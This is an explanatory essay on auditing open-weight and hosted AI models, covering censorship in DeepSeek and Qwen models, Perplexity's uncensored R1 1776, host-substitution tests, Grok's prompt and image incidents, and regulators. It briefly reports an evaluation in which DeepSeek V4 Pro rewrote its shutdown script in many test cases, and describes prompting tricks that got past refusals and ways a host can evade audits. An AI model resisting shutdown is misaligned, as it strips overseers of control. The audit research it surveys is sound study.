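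Naseh and colleagues also showed that it takes little training to put such a rule into a model. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the process with a few censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. Thirty were enough to make the model censor its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a customer who compared models by those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

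### The choice of a normal answer

Naseh and colleagues call it "global censorship" when R1 and the reference models all decline a request, and "local censorship" when only R1 declines. This is a practical way to separate political restrictions from refusals to explain how to build a bomb, but it makes three models from two American companies the standard for a normal answer. If one of those models wrongly flagged a question as unsafe, the question dropped out of the collection, and nobody learned how R1 would have handled it. A team in Shanghai that used Chinese models as its reference would have produced a different list, perhaps of questions that the American models declined and the Chinese models answered.

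How much this choice matters depends on the question. Soldiers killed many people in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that omits this is leaving out a fact, whichever models it is compared with. Taiwan's proper status is partly a matter of historical fact and partly a political dispute. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, gave R1 zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. The score is good evidence that R1 follows Beijing's line, but it also depends on what the benchmark counts as correct.

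Liu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by comparing each model with itself. They gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help people organize than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who have often tolerated harsh criticism while suppressing posts that could bring people into the streets.

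That experiment does not treat an American model's answers as correct, so it is probably the stronger evidence that the refusals are political. It cannot show that regulation caused them, because Chinese models also differ from American ones in their training data and methods, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences.

### Perplexity's rewrite

DeepSeek's license allowed anyone who disliked R1's answers to change them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so within weeks. In February 2025 it released a fine-tuned version named R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

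Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* describes Perplexity's method. The company employed experts to identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and used them to build a classifier, a program that flags questions on sensitive subjects in several languages. It then ran the classifier over its users' questions. It kept only questions that users had agreed to let it train on, and filtered out personal information. This produced about 40,000 prompts.

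Perplexity also needed a good answer to each prompt and the reasoning that led to it. It said finding these was one of its biggest challenges. But according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose where they came from.

eWeek described a test question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 gave an analysis covering possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers.

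Decentralization worked as its advocates say it should. Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's permission or cooperation to modify R1, and anyone could download its version. DeepSeek's own users still got the original model unless they knew about the alternative and switched.

On its model page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". To support this, it assembled more than 1,000 test examples and had human annotators and AI judges measure how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized reply. Perplexity wrote the test, chose the graders and picked the experts who selected the topics. The test was also narrower than the claim, because a model that answered every question about China confidently but wrongly would do well on evasion.

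Naseh and colleagues separately compared the accuracy of R1 1776 and the original R1 on 600 of their questions, prompting the original in a way that usually got past its refusals. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and o3 in 62.5 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a democratic manifesto from 2008. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false. The result is tentative, since the judges were AI models and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. But it gives a reason to doubt that removing refusals made the model factual.

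Such damage would not be surprising. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning writes patterns of avoidance into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Many people are therefore wrong to imagine safety or political training as a removable filter on top of a neutral model. Perplexity couldn't delete DeepSeek's rule, so it trained the model again and added its own preferences about how to answer.

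If a historian in Taipei thinks that R1 1776 gets her country's history wrong, she can write to Perplexity, publish her criticism or fine-tune her own version. A user of R1 in Beijing has fewer of these freedoms. But Perplexity doesn't have to reply or tell her which sources it used, and she has nowhere to appeal.

Many people would object to giving her an appeal if it meant that a government decided what a model should say about Taiwan. Their objection would be reasonable, because DeepSeek already works that way. Chinese authorities set the rules for DeepSeek's service and can enforce them, so they have more control than anyone else involved, and no voter can remove them. But democratic control need not extend to the content of answers. A legislature could require companies to publish their topic lists, name the sources of their training answers and respond to documented errors, while leaving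 questions of history to historians.

### A refusal that came back

Perplexity's test used a fixed set of examples, so it could find only the problems that the people who wrote them had thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for a model's forbidden topics without a list. The program gets the model to name topics it avoids, then has it write and carry out six requests about each one. If at least half of the requests fail, the program counts the topic as forbidden and uses it as a starting point for finding more.

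To see how much the crawler would miss, the researchers first ran it on Tulu 3, an open-source model whose developers had published its refusal training data. The crawler found 31 of the 36 topics in that data within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's summary, although the detailed results add up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, so the crawler added little on Tulu. It was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. When asked what it refused, that model listed subjects such as weapons and fraud but left out Chinese politics, which the crawler then found.

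Next, the researchers searched the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 for topics it refused to discuss. At full precision, it discussed Chinese politics freely. A quantized copy, with its weights rounded to 8 bits, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy did not. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the quantized copy skipped its reasoning and said it could not answer.

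The rounding may have erased part of Perplexity's work. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. If it moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and the 8-bit copy could store values only in steps of 0.01, both numbers would round to 0.50 and the change would disappear. If this happened to enough of the weights Perplexity had adjusted, some of R1's old behavior would return. Rager and colleagues did not establish the exact mechanism, but other researchers had already shown that rounding can bring back behavior a developer has removed.

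Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in answers from Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API had been giving customers the quantized model, while the company had evaluated the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025, which may be why Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they tested the service.

Outside scrutiny worked about as well here as it can. Outsiders found a fault that the company had missed, ran both versions to work out which one had it, and the company corrected its service. The company had good reason to do so because it had advertised the model as uncensored and its customers could easily check. But the correction did not extend to copies on other people's machines. R1 1776's page lists 12 quantized versions, and each would need its own test.

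The two teams got different results from DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. Rager and colleagues found refusals across many areas of Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues asked the same model their 10,030 questions and found censorship in only 0.15 percent of cases. Much of the gap may arise because Rager's crawler searches for the requests the model is most likely to refuse, while Naseh's list contained questions that had triggered censorship in the full-sized R1.

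### What the weights can reveal

Nobody can read a policy directly from R1's 671 billion weights, so researchers found the model's stock answers, and later Perplexity's quantization fault, by running models and reading the replies. Having the weights still helped, because researchers could experiment freely on a fixed copy that DeepSeek could not alter or withdraw.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. One is that looking inside a system is different from understanding it. For example, Google's engineers had complete access to the design of a photo app that labeled Black people as gorillas, and still could not say precisely where the fault was. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, rules and institutions around the code. For R1, that would include DeepSeek's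 instructions to its staff, its training examples and its dealings with regulators, none of which come with the weights.

Inspectors can easily misread R1's most visible sign of censorship, an empty reasoning section. Rager and colleagues found one in almost every refusal they examined in the 70-billion-parameter model. Skipping the reasoning made a refusal somewhat more likely but clearly wasn't the whole cause. When they forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three, including one about kinds of tea.

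Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured what different kinds of access gain an auditor. They asked two censored Qwen models 90 questions about sensitive subjects in China, then counted how many of some 1,500 facts each method brought out. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, with another model checking them, so an American model again supplied the standard. The main results were:

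- **Fine-tuning, which requires the weights.** The researchers trained the models on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model had originally revealed 26 percent of the facts. After this training it revealed 73 percent, more than with any other method.
- **Changing the prompt, which does not require the weights.** Giving the models examples of truthful answers, or presenting the question in an unusual format, worked well on the larger Qwen model. It also worked on three much bigger Chinese models, including a later version of R1.
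- **Reading the internals.** The researchers tried a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. They found no good evidence that it brought out hidden facts.

No method eliminated false answers. Fine-tuning improved both Qwen models, especially the smaller one. The training examples contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the models, which is strong evidence that the models were withholding information. The researchers did not fine-tune the three bigger models because of their size. Even some prompting methods require more control over the text than many closed services allow. Rager and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface supported the technique behind their crawler, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not.

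Examining a model's internals may yet prove more useful. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internals of two different models to find features that only one of them has. Its developers used it to find a feature in R1 and another in Qwen3 that they associate with alignment to the Chinese government. They then turned each feature up and down while the model answered 30 questions about subjects such as Hong Kong and the Dalai Lama, an experiment that requires access to the weights. But even a complete list of such features wouldn't show who wanted them there. Rager and colleagues concede that their method can't tell a deliberate refusal from an accident of the training data.

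Unlike most models, R1 also had many people who wanted to find its faults. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. R1's audience included university researchers, specialists in Chinese internet censorship and a commercial rival, all with the skill to test it and a reason to publish. A model that sorts benefit claims in a mid-sized city could attract no such audience, even if its weights were equally open.

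### Later models and DeepSeek's response

The audits do not seem to have changed how Chinese developers train their models. Casademunt and colleagues used their questions to score the honesty of three later open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5. All three scored below 30 out of 100. All six Chinese models failed the Taiwan benchmark, though MiniMax M2 got about half the questions right.

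In *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026), Quelle, Bright and colleagues tested whether 17 models would write social media posts for state propaganda campaigns. As a check, they also asked for posts based on well-founded criticism of China. The Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, complied with these requests 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with comparable harmless claims. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was the exception, so a Chinese company can evidently release a model without this pattern, or with much less of it. Quelle and colleagues used hosted services for all the models, and Kimi's host blocked some prompts before they reached the model. Their figures therefore mix restrictions in the weights with restrictions in the service, which Naseh and colleagues had been able to separate.

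In October 2026 a company called Interpretic AI followed Perplexity's approach. It measured how often Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B censored political answers in Chinese, then released its own version with the censorship removed. Like Perplexity, it also judged for itself whether the removal had worked. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication as of November 1, and no response from the Qwen team.

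DeepSeek's website has at times been more restrictive than its downloadable models. Naseh and colleagues found that official chatbots, including DeepSeek's, often blocked questions that the downloaded models answered, but the researchers could not examine how the blocking worked. The V4 results suggest that DeepSeek still had its political restrictions more than a year later.

The company has meanwhile become more open about other risks. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy in which it gave outside inspection as one reason to release weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek now requires one internal approval before it offers a model as a service and another before it publishes the weights. It also commissioned an outside evaluation of V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the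 evaluators designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The evaluators found that the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of test cases without the service's safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

*DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reported that the evaluation covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Political refusals were not among the five areas. A regulator could order DeepSeek to have the refusals tested and to publish the results, but the Chinese regulator has little reason to, because its own rules call for such restrictions.

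## Hosted Llama and Grok: how a deployed service can differ from published weights

Users of R1 1776 could at least see refusals, but most differences between a published model and the copy a company runs are harder to notice. Few people own the hardware for a large model, so most users of open-weight models rent them from hosts, which run the models on their own servers and charge for each request. A customer picks a name such as Llama 3.1 70B from a list and gets text back, but nothing in the text proves which weights produced it.

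A host may quantize a model to save money, add a watermark (a statistical pattern that lets the host recognize the model's output later), or set the model up incorrectly. Findings about the published weights may therefore not hold for the hosted copy.

### Comparing a host with the published weights

One answer from the host and one from the weights prove little, because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. Two identical copies will usually answer the same question in different words. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared many answers at once. Their method has four steps:

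1. The tester runs the published weights on a set of prompts and collects several answers to each. She then puts the same prompts to the host, with the same settings.
2. She scores pairs of answers for similarity, using a rule called a kernel, and combines the scores into one number. This number, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
3. She works out how large a gap chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle all the answers together, deal them into two random piles and compute the number again, many times over.
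4. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of the gaps from chance, she concludes that the host's copy differs from the weights.

Let x and x′ be two answers from the weights, y and y′ two answers from the host, k the kernel and E the average over many pairs. Then:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

The first two terms measure how well each source agrees with itself, and the last measures how well they agree with each other.

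Suppose the clinic in the invented town sends its model the same message about chest pain again and again. The published weights rate the message urgent 90 percent of the time and not urgent 10 percent. The host's copy rates it urgent 60 percent of the time and not urgent 40 percent. The kernel scores 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The three averages are:

- two answers from the weights: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
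- two answers from the host: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52
- one answer from each: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

So MMD² = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the host's copy behaved exactly like the weights, the three averages would be equal and the result would be 0.

A simpler audit could miss this difference. Outside auditors often ask each host for the model's most likely answer and check whether it is right. In the example, both copies would answer "urgent" and pass, even though the host's copy tells four times as many of these patients to wait.

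Two paragraphs from the same model almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. For example, "cat" and "car" score 2. They first tried it on models they had altered themselves. With 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for quantized and watermarked copies. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but it detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. Fine-tuning on computer code changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, so a host that adjusts a model for one purpose may also change it for others.

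In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues bought answers from nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one company's service for one model, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints differed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. None of Microsoft's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that could change the answers.

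Some of the gaps were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. In one example, the prompt broke off in the middle of a book title. Three continuations from Perplexity all gave the book the same publisher and year, while the continuations from Meta's weights varied more.

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the researchers shared nothing with Together before publication. Others can repeat the work, since the researchers released their software and a million model answers. Each audit of an endpoint cost less than a dollar.

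Open weights make this kind of audit possible. An outsider can notice that a closed model's answers have changed since last month, but has no independent copy to compare them with. An outsider with Meta's weights can check a host's service against them without permission from the host or Meta. This strongly supports treating openness as a condition of oversight.

But the audit did not require any host to explain itself, and a patient whose clinic rents a model from Perplexity will probably never hear about the results.

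### Why an honest host can fail, and a dishonest one pass

A failed test shows that the hosted copy differs from the published weights, but not why it differs or whether it is worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far a hosted copy was from the published weights and how much its accuracy differed.

Later work made both positive and negative test results look less certain. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured how often the same kind of test caught a quantized copy of a smaller model. The rate stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, about what a tester would get by accusing hosts at random. Gao and colleagues reported a far higher rate, so the test's strength evidently depends a lot on the model, the kind of quantization and the prompts. The 2025 study also found large differences between copies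 of a single model, even at a reputable host, because hosts use different software to run it.

A host can also cheat by sending some requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the real one. If it diverts 20 percent of requests, MMD² is multiplied by the square of that share, so a gap of 0.18 becomes 0.18 × 0.2² = 0.0072. A tester would need far more answers to tell such a small gap from chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists this partial substitution among the known ways to escape detection. Its own test places each of the host's answers in an ordered list of answers from the published weights. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the list.

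Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, point out that a host's own system prompt can also change the wording of a model's answers so much that a test wrongly indicates the host has swapped the model. They instead tested the model's choice of tools, such as whether it runs a search or opens a file, which a system prompt changes less. Their test detected every substitution in 630 pairs of models. When a host had only added a system prompt, the false positive rate was 7 percent.

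*CertClaim* (2026) argues that the tool test doesn't fully solve the problem. The test still compares the host with the claimed model in a single setup, and a host that changes its system prompt or sampling settings may also change which tools the model chooses. Other methods can also miss a modified version of the claimed model, because the claimed model is still its closest match.

Whether these are false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that paid for Llama 3.1 70B and got it with an extra system prompt cannot fairly complain that the host swapped the model. But a hidden instruction can change what a patient reads as much as different weights can. For public oversight, a test that reacts to every difference is arguably better, as long as someone can then ask the host what caused the difference.

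After Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, users kept reporting strange test scores. Many of these came from hosts or users who had chosen the wrong settings for randomness. But when Moonshot compared its own service with several outside hosts, it found widespread differences, which it described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company concluded that quality becomes "less controllable" as weights become more open and hosts more varied.

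In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 15, 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls, while the copy of K2 hosted by Fireworks made 1,703. All of Fireworks' calls were correctly formatted, so a customer who checked only for errors would have found nothing wrong.

Faults like these need not involve deceit. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a vLLM user's failed attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results. Part of the problem was the model's chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Moonshot had to correct the templates it distributed with the weights. A host that had downloaded the earlier files would have served the right weights and still got worse answers.

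Moonshot now publishes six checks that test whether the host enforces the right settings, whether the model reads images properly, whether long answers degrade and whether the model calls tools correctly. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. The company also planned a public ranking of hosts. It gives hosts early access to new models and helps the makers of vLLM and similar software fix faults in that software.

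These measures probably help customers, but they leave a private company in charge of the standard. Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it ranks, and it treats its own service as the correct version. It can embarrass a host but can't force it to change anything. Because its standard is fidelity to Kimi, a host that reproduced the political restrictions in K3 would score better than one that had removed them.

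### The weights that xAI published

Llama's hosts claim to serve the published model, and testers can check that claim. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has never made such a claim about its chatbot, Grok. People use Grok in a separate app and on X, Musk's social network, where they can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply.

xAI released its first weights on March 17, 2024, and described them in xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). They belonged to a model with 314 billion parameters, under a license that allowed almost any use. But xAI had saved this copy in October 2023, at the end of the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning for conversation. Anyone who ran it got a program that continued text, while people on X were talking to a version that xAI had trained further and not published.

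xAI next released weights in August 2025, for Grok 2. The model card, *Grok 2*, describes the model as "trained and used at xAI in 2024". This one was a finished chatbot, but xAI had already replaced it. Analytics India Magazine noted at the time that Grok 4 was available to users.

Grok 2 has not done much for decentralization either. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and running the model requires eight GPUs with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. The model card lists seven fine-tuned versions but no company that hosts the model. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the license forbids using Grok 2 to develop or train other large models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records no published training code.

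Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release Grok 3's weights in about six months. When asked on X in February 2026 whether xAI would still release them, he answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026). In July 2026 Reddit users were complaining that the weights had not appeared, according to a summary of their discussion, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. By August the company, now called SpaceXAI, had released a new flagship model, Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

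Researchers can still use old weights to study how xAI trained a chatbot in 2024 and check whether its faults persist in later versions. But nobody can use them to find out how Grok responds to users today, and fine-tuning Grok 2 doesn't change the Grok that people use on X.

### The prompts, and the changes behind the 2025 incidents

For a while, outsiders could learn more about Grok from its system prompts than from its weights. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had changed the prompt without approval, and xAI withdrew the instruction. Willison quotes Babuschkin as saying that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

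On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok account's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* pointed out that xAI never named the person. xAI promised stricter review and published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

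In July, users found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk had written on the subject. xAI changed Grok's prompt and published the change, so Willison (2025) could quote the new instruction, which told Grok to reason independently and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

In a worse incident the same month, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, and this time the published prompts did not help. xAI blamed several instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and could not find that sentence. xAI updated the public collection by hand and never included the prompt that had steered Grok in public, so even a careful reader of the collection would have had no warning.

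The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared AI companies' practices in November 2025 and credited xAI with regularly publishing the full prompts for its Grok products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. But in August 2026, xAI's list of projects on GitHub gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, while other projects on the list had been updated that August. The published prompts thus went without an update through the image scandal of early 2026 and the launch of a new flagship model. Because xAI had published them voluntarily, nobody had an official way to object when the updates stopped.

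When xAI blamed a sentence in the prompt for the antisemitic posts, outsiders could not check the claim. If they had also had the current weights, they could have run Grok with and without the sentence to see whether the remarks disappeared. They might have learned that the prompt was only part of the cause. To be sure the results applied to X, they would also have needed to compare their copy with the @grok account, using a test like Gao and colleagues'.

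In each of these incidents, outsiders found the fault and xAI corrected it, mostly within days. The quick corrections were good for users, but they also show how much power a few people had over the service, since one employee with access to the prompt could change overnight what Grok told users across X.

### The image-editing scandal

Late in 2025, X users began asking @grok to alter photographs of real people. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a few words, and Grok would post a version showing her undressed or in a sexual pose. People did this with pictures of children too. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of sexualized images of children at about 23,000.

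People detected the abuse because @grok posted its pictures publicly, where the victims, other users and journalists could see them. The same tool in the private Grok app could have caused the same harm with far fewer witnesses. Published weights played no part in exposing the abuse, because Grok 2 is a text model and even a complete examination of it would have revealed nothing about image editing.

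On January 5, 2026, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asked X to explain how the images had spread on such a scale. X's reply did not satisfy Ofcom, which opened a formal investigation on January 12, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X restricted the @grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the pictures, but those who still could were paying X. After California also opened an inquiry, X announced limits on the editing itself, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

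Politis' *'X' Rated* reported in January that Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok altogether, and that France, Germany and Australia were investigating it. A ban also takes the chatbot away from people who use it harmlessly, but Indonesia and Malaysia did not need Grok's weights or X's agreement to impose one.

The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to X. The Commission had already requested information about Grok's antisemitic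 posts in September 2025, according to the news site IT-Online.

### What the regulators obtained

The dates of the changes, set beside the regulators' actions, give some idea of which ones the law can take credit for.

| Change to Grok or X | Who found the fault | Legal pressure when the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: xAI withdraws the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump | Users | None known |
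| May 2025: xAI corrects the altered prompt and publishes its prompts | Users | None known |
| July 2025: xAI tells Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's views | Users | None known |
| July 2025: xAI withdraws the instructions it blamed for antisemitic posts | Users | The Commission's questions came two months later |
| January 2026: X limits @grok's image tools to paying subscribers | Victims, users and journalists | Ofcom had demanded an explanation |
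| January 2026: X limits the editing of images | Victims, users and journalists | Ofcom and California had opened investigations |
| By October 2026: X closes a gap in its age checks for pornography | Ofcom | Ofcom raised the fault during its formal investigation |

The last change is the only one that a regulator clearly brought about. Ofcom used its legal powers to gather evidence and found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes open pornographic posts that X meant to restrict. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X made immediate changes after Ofcom raised the problem. The fault did not involve Grok's weights, and according to Ofcom it was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the investigation. An outside researcher might eventually have found the fault, but would have had to rely on publicity to get it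 fixed.

The changes of January 2026 are harder to classify. No regulator had ordered them, and X might have made them even without the investigations, since it also faced public anger and two bans. But companies also make changes to avoid being ordered to, and that seems to have worked here. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly readjusted its filters. X can still undo its voluntary changes unless a regulator makes them mandatory.

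Ofcom's powers do not depend on open weights. It can send legally binding requests for information and fine a company that answers late or inaccurately. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have X blocked in Britain. Ofcom answers to Parliament, which wrote the law it enforces. The arrangement therefore includes all three stages in Bovens's test and the democratic mandate that a company like Moonshot lacks.

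So far, though, Ofcom has mainly used the first stage. By October 14, 2026, nine months after opening the case, it had issued no provisional decision, and it had set aside the parts about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. X can respond to any provisional findings before Ofcom makes a final decision. Such safeguards are reasonable, because a regulator that can shut down a social network should have to prove its case, but they also mean that someone whose altered photograph circulated in January has waited most of a year to learn whether X broke the law.

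The Online Safety Act also covers only some uses of Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act applies to services on which users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. When @grok posts an altered picture on X, other users can see it, so X's duties under the Act apply. When the separate Grok app makes the same picture for one person, without searching the internet, the Act generally doesn't apply unless the picture is pornographic, and then the main duty is to check the viewer's age. Ofcom said that it therefore could not investigate the app's creation of illegal images, which are also harder for outsiders to see than those posted on X.

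Other parts of British law fill some of this gap. On February 6, 2026, it became a crime to create an intimate image of somebody without their consent or to ask for one, so users can be prosecuted for the request itself. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI on February 3. It can examine how the companies developed Grok and used personal data, including whether they built in enough safeguards. Ofcom said that any change to its powers would be up to the government and Parliament. Changing the law is slow, but voters can at least press their representatives to do it.

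X's risk reports to the European Commission show the weakness of letting companies assess their own risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual reports mentions Grok as a risk, even though X had built Grok into its service. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged that it had the material under control. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the law required X to assess it either way. If the Commission agrees, it could stop other platforms from leaving chatbots they have added to their services out of their risk reports.

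Much of what the Commission needs to know is not in any model file. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A regulator can ask a company how many people work on safety, what they warned about and who overruled them. No one could learn these things from published weights, though outsiders might have used the weights to show how easily the model made such pictures.

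The Commission had still not decided the case when Vergnolle's article appeared on December 3, 2026. The €120 million fine it had imposed on X in December 2025 concerned other matters. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures was taking effect that week, and Vergnolle questioned whether new rules would achieve much while the Commission had yet to enforce the old ones. Meanwhile, the American government was pressing European regulators to go easier on platforms.

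## Hugging Face: millions of modified models on one company's platform

When Ofcom wanted to know how pictures altered by Grok had spread, it knew which company to ask. An investigator with a similar question about a modified copy of Llama or Qwen would first have to find out who had modified it. The best place to start would be Hugging Face, which runs the main public website for sharing AI models. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and most models are free for anyone to download. The site holds more than 3 million models, according to Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face.

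Hugging Face's records make it possible to measure how far open weights have spread control over AI, and who has gained it.

### Whose models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4 percent of the downloads.

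Raw download counts would have been misleading because software does much of the downloading. For example, vLLM automatically downloads a small, old Meta model when its developers test their code. So the researchers counted at most one download per user per day, and for most comparisons they ignored models more than a year old.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. By 2025 they had only a marginal share, while developers outside the top 20 had gone from about 20 percent to more than half. Companies lost ground as a group, and individuals gained most of it:

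| Who uploaded the model | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Volunteer communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

The figures in the table cover 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Hired annotators examined these models by hand.

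Chinese developers also gained. In the year to August 2025, their new models drew 17.1 percent of downloads, against 15.8 percent for American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for most of the Chinese share. Models from individual users drew 33.8 percent and those from international or online groups drew 23.8 percent, but Longpre and colleagues did not assign either group to a country. Models attributed to China or the United States therefore made up only about a third of downloads.

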